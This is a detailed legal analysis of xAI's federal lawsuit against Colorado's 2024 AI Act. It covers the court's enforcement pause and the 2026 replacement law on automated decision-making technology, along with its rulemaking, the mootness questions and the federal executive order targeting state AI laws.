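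Some reports also get the judge or the timetable wrong. On April 24, Domenico only referred the first motion to Chung, but Cole writes in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Domenico granted the pause that day, within hours of the request. The order mentions only the adoption of rules as the start of xAI's 28 days, but Bloomberg Government and Fisher Phillips both report that the passage of a replacement law could also start them. Under that reading, xAI's motion would have been due in early or mid-June.

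### Every company, or only xAI?

The first clause appears to cover everybody, because it bars enforcement for "alleged violations of SB24-205" without limiting whose violations. It mentions xAI only to set the cut-off, which depends on the ruling on xAI's motion.

Most of the lawyers who wrote about the order read it that way. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the law as "effectively frozen". Fisher Phillips thinks the order protects employers in general, and Proskauer tells employers they have "welcome clarity" that Colorado will not enforce the law on June 30. Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the order a short-term reprieve for businesses that develop or use the AI systems the law covers.

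Cooper and colleagues take a narrower view. They report that Weiser agreed not to enforce the law "against xAI", and they advise other companies to keep watching the case to learn whether they must comply. This may reflect what the parties told the court. An April 24 motion included a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, according to the Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

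The parties filed two motions that day, and the Gazette does not specify which one contained the promise. If the first motion did, the parties may have broadened the promise when the Justice Department joined, since the department's complaint also concerns companies that use AI systems. If the revised motion did, Chung's wording went further than the parties had asked, and a judge might later read it more narrowly.

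General law doesn't settle the question either. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs full relief. So if Colorado had opposed xAI, a judge would have had little basis for protecting every company. But parties can agree to more than a court could impose. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city settle a discrimination suit on terms that may have been broader than a court could have ordered after a trial.

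The broader reading fits the text better, so the Denver retailer would have a good argument if the attorney general investigated it. The federal rules let someone outside a case enforce an order that grants them relief. Still, the attorney general could ask the court to clarify that the order protects only xAI, and ignoring the law in the meantime would be risky for the retailer.

The answer makes little practical difference until the rules are final, because Weiser told the court that he did not intend to enforce the law before then, and he did not limit that statement to xAI. In the invented timetable, the dispute would matter from January 1, when the 2026 law takes effect, through May 15.

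### Why each side agreed

Weiser's alternative was to defend a law that he had spent a year asking the legislature to fix or delay. A hearing before June 30 would have required him to argue that the 2024 law was constitutional while legislators were working on its replacement. He might also have lost, as he had in the same court over Colorado's social media warnings. He gave up little in April, since the law was not yet in effect and he had not written any rules. He could give up more later, because the order also delays enforcement of a replacement that he might prefer.

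xAI got protection without having to prove anything. In March it had failed to get a preliminary injunction against California's training-data law because, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), it had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets. In Colorado, it would have had to prepare a motion against a law that might be gone within weeks. Under the deal it could wait for the final rules, drop any claims that no longer applied and challenge whatever remained. It did have to postpone its chance of an early ruling that building an AI model is protected speech.

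The Justice Department stayed in the case, its first challenge to a state AI law, and avoided an early ruling on its equal protection theory, which a judge might have rejected. It could also count on Colorado not enforcing the 2024 law that summer, which was its immediate aim in joining the case.

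## What did Colorado put in the law's place?

The 2026 law requires companies to tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them and to give them some chance to contest it. It does not require anyone to look for discrimination by the software or prevent it. A person who suffers discrimination has to rely on Colorado's older laws, although the legislature added rules on how AI developers and their customers share liability under those laws.

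### Which tools the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" and no longer refers to high-risk systems or algorithmic discrimination. The technology it covers processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. A company has duties only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

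The requirement that an AI tool affect the outcome settles a point the 2024 law left unclear. The legislature also excluded tools that people use solely to organize or summarize information for human review, so the law almost certainly doesn't cover the judge who has AI list clerkship applicants in a spreadsheet.

The new test could be hard to apply in closer cases. A recruiter who saw a low score might say she would have rejected the applicant anyway, much as employers can under New York City's hiring ordinance. Colorado's definition makes that excuse harder to use, since it lists scoring and ranking as examples of material influence. The attorney general may also write rules that presume influence in some situations.

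The new law still covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but it no longer covers legal services. The legislature also excluded advertising, search, product recommendations, fraud prevention and several other uses.

The largest exclusion is for health care. Hospitals, health plans and others covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt from nearly all of the new duties, except when they make employment decisions. If a Denver hospital uses AI to decide who sees a specialist, it only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. It must disclose more if AI helps decide who gets financial assistance. A health care provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. The Utah clinic in the earlier example would therefore owe its Colorado patient more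 than the Denver hospital would, if the clinic did business in Colorado.

The new law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms, and it exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. The 2024 law lacked such accommodations or had less developed versions of them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

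### What developers and deployers must do

A developer must give each deployer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also give deployers the information they need for their own notices, and tell them about important updates within a reasonable time. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. A company doesn't have to provide documentation if, for example, someone else uses its general-purpose product to pick tenants without its encouragement.

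A deployer must notify people before it uses such a tool on them, but a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, whether or not the person asks. It must also explain how to request more information, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) incorrectly reported that people would get details only if they asked within 30 days.

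Both kinds of company must keep records for three years. Neither has to test for bias.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, the same as under the 2024 law. Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that chance.

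Fixing some violations will be of little use. A retailer, for example, can post a missing notice within 60 days, but it may have filled the job by then.

In January 2028 and January 2029, the attorney general must also tell legislators how many cases the office has filed and how many companies it has given a chance to fix violations. This reporting requirement expires with the cure period.

### The two laws compared

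| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after a substantial modification | None |
| Developer's disclosures | Uses, limits, training data, bias testing and steps to reduce risk, plus a website summary | Uses, known limits and risks, categories of training data and instructions |
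| Notice before a decision | Notice with a plain-language description of the system | Notice that the company uses such a tool, which can be a public posting |
| Explanation of a rejection | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the tool's role within 30 days, with data types and sources on request |
| Appeal | Human review where technically feasible | Human review where commercially reasonable |
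| Diversity exemption | Included | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Existing discrimination law | Still applied | Still applies, with liability divided by fault |

The legislature removed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, along with the diversity exemption, which was an exception to that definition. It also dropped the general rule that businesses must tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. It removed the 2024 law's partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but it also removed most of the duties that exemption covered, such as impact assessments.

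### What the rejected applicant gains and loses

Under the 2026 law, the Denver retailer's résumé tool is clearly covered, because applicants who score 70 or less do not get an interview. Suppose again that a woman scores 62 because the tool marks her down for the three years she spent at home with her children.

The software company has to tell the retailer about known risks. If it has tested the tool and found that employment gaps lower women's scores, it probably has to disclose that, but if it has never checked, it may have nothing to disclose. The 2024 law also covered reasonably foreseeable risks and required developers to describe their testing, so a developer gained less by not testing.

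The retailer can post its notice on its careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting the woman, it has to tell her that it did not select her for an interview and that a program scored her résumé. It probably does not have to tell her why she scored 62. The 2024 law would have required it to give her the principal reasons for her rejection, which might have revealed the problem with the gap.

The bill's main sponsor, Senator Rodriguez, said in a statement quoted by Colorado Newsline that people who are denied a job or housing, lose their health care or see their insurance rates jump "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". But the act does not clearly give job applicants those criteria, and it exempts most of the health care and insurance decisions he mentioned. The attorney general's rules could require fuller explanations from the companies the act covers.

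If she asks, the retailer must tell her the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as long as the developer has passed that information on. She can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not the score itself, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores.

The definition of human review may be her best new protection. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to overturn the decision. They must consider available primary evidence, such as her résumé, and not simply defer to the score. They must also be able to learn the principal factors behind the score, so the retailer may discover that the gap caused her rejection even if she never does.

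But the retailer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company with thousands of applicants for a few jobs could argue that it cannot afford to reconsider them all. The law also sets no deadline for the review and does not require the retailer to keep the job open. The attorney general has to write rules on these rights and published a first draft in August (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026).

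Her greatest loss is that no company has to check whether the tool marks down women generally. She can't tell from her own rejection. The 2024 law assigned that check to the developer and the retailer, through the duty of care and the yearly assessments.

### Who pays if the tool discriminates

If the applicant discovers a pattern, she can sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act or another older law. Under the 2026 law, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in such a case, and the court must divide responsibility according to fault. If the court awarded her $50,000 and found the software company 60 percent at fault, the company would normally owe $30,000 and the retailer $20,000.

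A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the retailer had bought software for scheduling shifts and used it to score résumés, the retailer would be liable, not the developer. Neither company can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, though both can buy insurance. A company also cannot defend itself by showing that it sent every required notice or that a computer made the decision.

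It is less clear whether these rules let her sue anyone she could not have sued before. The legislature stated twice that it was creating no new private right of action. A developer could therefore argue that it is liable only where an older statute covers it, and employment discrimination statutes mainly cover employers. She could answer that the words "developer or deployer" would then add little. Workday has been litigating a similar question under federal law since 2023, so a clear rule that developers can be liable would help applicants in Colorado.

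### The start date and a gap in the repeal

The 2026 law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to decisions made on or after that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law, but the April 27 order delays only enforcement.

The legislature drafted the repeal of the 2024 law less carefully. The bill as introduced would have repealed that law as soon as Polis signed. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for provisions on rules, funding and a few other matters. Read literally, the final version delays the repeal too, so the 2024 law's duties would have begun on June 30 and run for six months.

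Legislators almost certainly did not intend this gap. The Colorado Sun reported that the bill moved the start of regulation from June to January, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concluded that the 2024 law would never take effect. The gap made little practical difference because of the April 27 order. Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

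### From draft to signature

The new law began with a working group that Polis appointed in October 2025. Colorado Newsline reported that the group had 18 members, that its meetings were not fully open to the public, and that its format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reported that business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups.

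Liability had been the hardest issue in the 2025 special session. One proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could have collected the full amount from either company. The working group agreed instead to divide liability by fault. On March 17, Polis announced that the group's members had unanimously endorsed a draft.

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) contained most of what became law, including the test of material influence, the 30-day explanation and the "commercially reasonable" limit on human review. This draft included no duty to prevent discrimination. It gave companies a 90-day grace period to fix violations and set no date for that provision to expire, while the final law allows 60 days and ends the provision in 2030. The final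 law also requires the attorney general to write rules on correction and human review, whereas the draft required rules only on the explanations.

Rodriguez and Senate President Coleman introduced the bill on the evening of May 1, twelve days before the session was due to end. The legislative history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows how quickly it moved:

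- May 5: a Senate committee approved it 5 to 0.
- May 7: the Senate passed it 34 to 1.
- May 9: the House passed an amended version 57 to 6.
- May 12: the Senate accepted the House's changes, again by 34 to 1.
- May 14: Polis signed it.

The amendments changed little of substance apart from the start date. Legislators added $46,190 to fund 0.4 of a full-time position in the attorney general's department. They also changed "other law" to "existing law" in the liability rules. A developer might argue that the new wording limits the rules to discrimination statutes already in force in 2026.

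### Divided support

Supporters told the Senate committee that the bill was a delicate compromise and that major amendments would undo it, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026). Critics objected to the cure period and wanted fuller disclosures. They also asked that individuals be allowed to sue, because the attorney general's office has limited resources. The concern about resources has some basis, since the budget covers less than half of one employee's time, which will not allow much investigation of employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

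Groups that are usually allied took different positions on the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition among the supporters, while Consumer Reports asked for amendments. Both groups had signed the 2024 coalition letter. Labor was also split, with the state teachers' union supporting the bill and a communications workers' local and the Boulder Area Labor Council wanting changes.

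Business groups were also divided. The Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Hospital Association testified in favor, but the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. Its president, Loren Furman, had served on the working group and praised the draft in March for its liability rules and for creating no new right to sue. Trade groups for credit-data companies and technology startups also wanted changes.

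After the final vote, the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step". Its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). That praise assumes the bill's liability rules reach developers whom older laws did not.

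EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, D.C., was more critical in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), noting that the bill removed many safety and testing requirements. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill because he preferred some regulation to none, but told The Colorado Sun that it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from systems that even their makers sometimes cannot explain. He wants individuals to be able to sue.

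In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Coleman emphasized that businesses could reasonably comply with the bill. Rodriguez sounded less satisfied, saying that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the bill had fewer consumer protections than he would have liked.

### Whether the lawsuit caused the change

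The working group's draft, which dropped the duty of care, came out 23 days before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not cause Colorado to drop it. Covington's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), written on March 27, described the draft as a narrower system of disclosure, recordkeeping and notice. MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* reported that the draft removed the algorithmic discrimination standard and left discrimination to existing law.

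Pressure to change the law dated back to Polis's reservations in 2024. By March 2026, critics were also blaming it for the decision by Palantir, a technology company, to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, according to The Sum & Substance.

Federal pressure may have played a part before the suit, since Trump's December order singled out the law while the working group was still meeting. But the group had begun work two months before the order, and it was trying to settle disputes over liability and appeals that Colorado's legislators had failed to resolve in 2025.

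The argument that the lawsuit influenced the rewrite rests on timing. Two attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025. In 2026, nobody introduced a bill for more than six weeks after the draft appeared. Then the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, Chung paused enforcement on April 27, and Rodriguez introduced the bill on May 1. The suit also weakened anyone who wanted to keep the 2024 law, because blocking the replacement would have left them with a law that Weiser could not enforce for the time being and that a judge might later strike down.

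But the calendar also explains this sequence. The session was due to end on May 13 and the 2024 law was due to start on June 30, so legislators had to act in early May or call another special session. The pause may even have reduced the urgency, because companies no longer faced penalties that summer, but they would still have had to comply, so most of the pressure from the deadline remained.

The margins were also so wide that the suit is unlikely to have decided the votes. The bill would have failed only if 17 of its 34 supporters in the Senate, or 25 of its 57 in the House, had voted no. The suit could have mattered earlier, by persuading the sponsors to introduce the bill or the working group's members to stand by their agreement. None of the sponsors or advocates The Colorado Sun quoted after the vote cited the lawsuit as a reason.

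Legislators were probably not responding mainly to xAI's complaint, because their clearest changes to the draft do not address it. They shortened the time companies have to fix violations, which makes the law slightly stricter for developers. They also kept the draft's broad definition of a consumer, which includes Colorado residents who are out of state, although xAI had objected to the same reach in the 2024 law.

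## What is left of the lawsuit after the repeal?

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows only one event since the April 27 order, a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. As of that update, xAI had not asked for a preliminary injunction or amended its complaint, and nobody had moved to dismiss the case. xAI had not missed its 28-day deadline, because the 28 days start only when the attorney general adopts final rules.

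### Unfinished rules

Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed proposed rules on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also cover the Chatbot Safety Act, a separate Colorado law on conversational AI that takes effect the same day as the 2026 law. The office promised a revised draft by September 23, released it on October 6, and held a public hearing on October 26.

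The most important question for the rules is when a score or ranking "materially influences" a decision, because a company otherwise has no duties under the 2026 law. To meet that test, the output must be more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. Under the first, a factor was de minimis only if its effect was trifling, however much other factors mattered. Under the second, it could be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopts the second, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections.

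Both versions presumed that a score influenced any decision that matched it. Suppose a recruiter at the Denver retailer reads every résumé alongside its score and rejects a woman with a low score of 62. Under the second version, the retailer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had studied the résumé herself, understood the job and had the authority to decide either way. If the retailer instead turned away everyone who scored 70 or less, it would have no such evidence.

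Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it applies even when a trained reviewer agrees with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but the employer, unlike the applicant, knows how it made the decision, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence.

The October draft would also entitle the rejected applicant to more information than the act clearly requires. Crenshaw reports that the applicant could ask for her score, and that the retailer would have to name its data sources, including particular data brokers, schools and social media companies. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of sources, and warns that people could use their scores to work out how a model operates.

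At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Weiser must adopt the final version before January 1 and does not appear to have done so as of early December.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the new law on January 1

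If the April 27 order covers the 2026 law, as it seems to, Attorney General Weiser cannot enforce that law on January 1, because xAI has not yet filed the motion that the pause depends on. The motion is due 28 days after Weiser adopts the rules, which would be January 7 if he adopts them on December 10 and January 28 if he waits until December 31. The federal court in Colorado ordinarily gives the other side 21 days to respond, so a ruling before February is unlikely. If Weiser misses his deadline for adopting the rules, the 28 days will not start and the pause will last longer.

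The parties could also disagree about whether "final adoption" means the day an official adopts a rule or the day it takes effect. Those dates can be weeks apart, because under Colorado's administrative procedure law a rule normally takes effect no sooner than 20 days after publication. A careful lawyer would count from the earlier date.

Companies still have to comply from January 1. Weiser's office promised in the letter that accompanied the October draft to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions and asks instead for a year's delay, a grace period or staged deadlines. The April 27 order gives firmer protection to any company it covers, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers anyone except xAI.

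xAI might also try to use the order against the Chatbot Safety Act. That act requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are dealing with AI, estimate users' ages and protect minors, and it amends the same part of Colorado's consumer protection statute as the 2024 law. The order covers legislation "replacing or amending" the 2024 law. But the parties were asking for time to see how Colorado would replace its rules on AI decisions, and a judge would probably be reluctant to extend their agreement to a law about conversations with chatbots.

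### When a repeal ends a lawsuit

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot if events leave the judge unable to give the plaintiff any useful relief, and repealing the challenged law usually has that effect. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), gun owners challenged a city rule that kept them from taking handguns to second homes or shooting ranges outside the city. The city changed the rule while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Court found the claim against the old rule moot and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider any dispute over the new one.

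Repealing a law does not always end a lawsuit over it. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), the Supreme Court decided the case even though a Texas city had removed the disputed language from its arcade licensing law, because the city planned to restore the language if the case ended. Colorado's legislators have announced no plan to bring back the 2024 law, and only seven of them voted against replacing it.

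A more useful precedent for xAI is *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993). Jacksonville had reserved a share of its contracts for minority-owned businesses. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge, the city replaced the program with a narrower one that still gave some contractors a preference. The Court held that the case was not moot, because the new program harmed the challengers "in the same fundamental way", even if it harmed them less. A judge applying that test in Colorado would compare the 2024 and 2026 laws claim by claim.

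xAI has one argument that even its original claims are still alive. Because of the gap in the repeal, the 2024 law may still be on the books until January 1, and the Colorado Department of Law cites a section of the 2024 law as one source of its power to write the new rules. Colorado also has a general statute that preserves penalties incurred under a law before its repeal. On this reading, xAI could in theory face penalties for anything it did or failed to do between June 30 and December 31. But the April 27 order protects xAI for the whole period. A written promise from the attorney general not to pursue those months would remove what little risk is left.

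The case cannot continue over money either. xAI did not seek damages, and it could not have collected them from a state official sued in his official capacity. It asked for legal fees, but in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) the Supreme Court denied fees to drivers who had won a preliminary injunction before Virginia repealed the law they were challenging. xAI has won less than those drivers, since Chung only approved an agreement.

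### The claims that lost their target

Count VI challenged the diversity exemption, which the legislature removed. The 2026 law does not favor any reason for treating groups differently, so nothing in it is open to the same challenge.

The Justice Department's claim that Colorado authorized discrimination fails for the same reason. Its other claim, that the state forced companies to discriminate, depended on the duty of care. The department complained that deployers had to monitor their systems' real-world outputs, assess the risk of unlawful differences and take corrective action, none of which the 2026 law requires.

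The department could try to base a new claim on the rules that divide liability between developers and deployers. It might argue that a company that could be liable for disparate impact still has a reason to balance its results by race. But that reason comes from older discrimination laws, which would apply even if the court struck down the 2026 law. The department would therefore be challenging disparate-impact liability itself, which Congress wrote into federal employment law.

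Count I is also much weaker now. xAI argued that the duty of care would make it retrain Grok and so change what it expresses. The 2026 law lets a developer leave its model unchanged as long as it describes the model's known limitations. xAI could argue that sharing liability with employers still pressures it to change Grok, but that would be awkward because xAI repeatedly offers Colorado's existing discrimination laws as the better alternative in its complaint.

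### Disclosure and the other surviving claims

The compelled-speech claim in Count II is the most likely to survive, because developers still have to write documents for their customers. But it will be harder to win, because the legislature dropped the disclosures that most depended on Colorado's idea of discrimination. The remaining disclosures are mostly ordinary product information, much like the California summaries that Judge Bernal declined to block, except that they go to business customers instead of the public.

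The final rules could change this. The Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, including the methods and results, and say so if they had done none. A rule requiring both would help the Denver retailer, which otherwise might never learn that nobody had checked its résumé tool for bias. It would also give xAI stronger grounds for a challenge. Developers disagree about which fairness measures to use, so xAI could object to presenting its results on the state's terms. It would have little basis for objecting to a requirement to disclose that it had run no tests, because that disclosure is plainly factual.

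If xAI challenges the 2026 law, it will have to show again that the law applies to it. Its standing in April is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025) that once a plaintiff amends its complaint, the court's jurisdiction depends on the amended version. Showing that the law applies will be harder this time, because the 2026 law covers only developers that provide a tool for consequential decisions, and Grok's current usage policy forbids automated consequential decisions.

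xAI's original examples, from health care and legal services, have also become less helpful, because the 2026 law leaves out most such decisions. The department has also asked whether the rules should make clear that a vendor owes nothing when its customer is exempt. xAI would do better to identify a lender, insurer or landlord that buys Grok to help make decisions about people. The August draft also extended duties to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, which might matter if another company turned Grok into a hiring tool. And if SpaceXSI, which now provides Grok, is a separate company, it may need to join the case or replace xAI.

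xAI needs to rewrite Count V because the legislature removed "reasonable care", "historical discrimination", "credible report" and "substantial factor" from the law. But "substantial factor" may return through the rules. In the August version, the definition that the October draft reportedly adopted began by describing a de minimis factor as one "that is not a substantial factor". If that wording survives, xAI can repeat its complaint that nobody knows what "substantial" means. Colorado could answer that the rules, unlike the 2024 law, give guidance by listing considerations to weigh and ways to rebut the presumption.

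A consumer group could also argue that the rule's definition exempts decisions the legislature meant to cover, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. That argument would concern the attorney general's authority under Colorado law, an issue xAI's constitutional claims do not raise.

Count III is still available because the 2026 law protects Colorado residents even when they are in other states. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits. But in the Utah clinic example, the law now mainly requires documentation from xAI, so xAI would have trouble claiming that Colorado controls how it builds Grok in California.

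A Commerce Clause challenge to the health care exemption might be stronger. The exemption favors providers with a location in Colorado, and the dormant Commerce Clause mainly targets that kind of local preference. The Utah clinic would be the natural plaintiff, but xAI could try to assert its customers' rights, as the Supreme Court let a beer seller do in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Even a victory might change little, because a judge could extend the exemption to out-of-state clinics and leave the rest of the law alone.

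Count IV, on the burden on interstate commerce, is weaker than before. xAI's main burden was redesigning Grok for the whole country, which the 2026 law does not require. Keeping records and updating documents costs money, but Crenshaw complains that Weiser's office has published no estimate of how much. Without such figures, a judge could hardly find the cost "clearly excessive".

xAI would also need to show irreparable harm to get an injunction. The Colorado court could not fairly blame the company for delay, as AI Challenge Watch reports that the Minnesota court did, because its own order told xAI to wait for the rules. A violation of free speech rights usually counts as irreparable harm, so Count II would help here too. The vagueness and commerce claims would be harder to present as urgent while companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation.

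### The Justice Department's place in the case

The Justice Department could join because xAI was seeking relief from a denial of equal protection. If xAI drops Count VI, the department does not automatically stop being a party, because the statute sets conditions for joining a case but does not cover what happens if they are no longer met. But the department needs a live claim of its own to obtain anything from the court.

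*Pasadena* would not solve this problem, because the desegregation order in that case was still in force and the school district still wanted to change it. In Colorado, Weiser or his successor could ask the court to dismiss both of the department's claims as moot.

The department could then try to amend its complaint. The April 27 order sets a deadline for xAI's amended complaint but does not mention one for the government. An amendment about speech or interstate commerce would probably face the objection from *Solomon* that Congress had not authorized the government to bring the claim. The department could more easily support xAI with a friend-of-the-court brief on whatever claims xAI keeps.

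xAI has a reason to keep the case open even if most of its complaint is obsolete. Because Weiser has not answered, federal rules let xAI drop its own claims without the court's permission. But a temporary order normally ends with the lawsuit that produced it. As long as the case continues and the order remains in place, Colorado cannot enforce the 2026 law against xAI, including the parts that xAI has never challenged.

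### A new defendant

Weiser, who could not run for attorney general again because of term limits, won the Democratic primary for governor, The Colorado Sun reported. Jena Griswold, the Democratic secretary of state, won the November 3 election to succeed him as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. Terms for Colorado's executive officers begin on the second Tuesday in January, so she takes office on January 12, 2027. If Weiser adopts the rules after December 15, xAI's motion will be due after Griswold takes office.

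xAI does not have to sue her separately. It sued Weiser in his official capacity, and under Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a successor automatically takes the place of an official who leaves office during such a case. The case continues under her name even if nobody files a motion. She will also be bound by the April 27 order, but not by Weiser's informal promise to concentrate on the worst violations.

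Griswold does not appear to have said publicly how she would handle the lawsuit or the 2026 law. KOAA News 5's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado's next Attorney General* (2026) describes a campaign mainly about rights, public safety and federal policy. As secretary of state, she supported a 2024 Colorado law requiring disclosure of AI-generated deepfakes of political candidates, which suggests she does not object to state regulation of AI in general.

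She could leave the pause in place and wait for xAI's motion, or ask the court to end the pause and dismiss the outdated claims. The second option might let her enforce the 2026 law sooner, but xAI could respond by amending its complaint and seeking an injunction against the new disclosure duties.

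## How does the case fit the federal campaign against state AI laws?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, four months before xAI sued Colorado. He argued in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and that some laws regulate business outside the state that passed them. His example of ideological bias was Colorado's 2024 law, the only state AI law he named. xAI later made versions of all three arguments in its lawsuit.

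Trump gave his administration six assignments:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce also had to withhold some broadband money from the states on that list, and other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
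- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers had to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on how states buy and use AI themselves.

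### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, and *The Coming AI Preemption War*, an analysis by the law firm Manatt, notes that it cannot preempt state law on its own. Congress can authorize an agency to make binding rules that preempt state law, but it has passed no general AI law that would let an agency override Colorado's.

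The Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. Texas refused because its own rules barred another appeal. The Court sided with Texas, since neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum was binding federal law.

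Trump therefore has to work through courts, agencies or Congress. In court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Showing that the law is more than "minimally burdensome" is not enough, because that standard is Trump's policy, not a legal test. The department's Colorado complaint cites the order's policy statements, according to Barnes & Thornburg, but those statements do not help prove that Colorado denied anyone equal protection.

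### The Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, a day before her deadline. The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) makes her, or a deputy she chooses, the chair and the associate attorney general the vice chair. The other members come from several offices, including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office.

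The order suggests two grounds for lawsuits, interference with interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations, and allows any other ground the attorney general thinks valid. In Colorado, the department relied only on equal protection.

The department does not appear to have started its own lawsuit against a state AI law. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's arguments in Minnesota. It formed another AI task force in November, but this one will coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

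### A missing list and $20 billion

The Commerce Department had not published its list by April 24, more than six weeks after the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). It does not appear to have done so since. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had expected the list to include Colorado's 2024 law.

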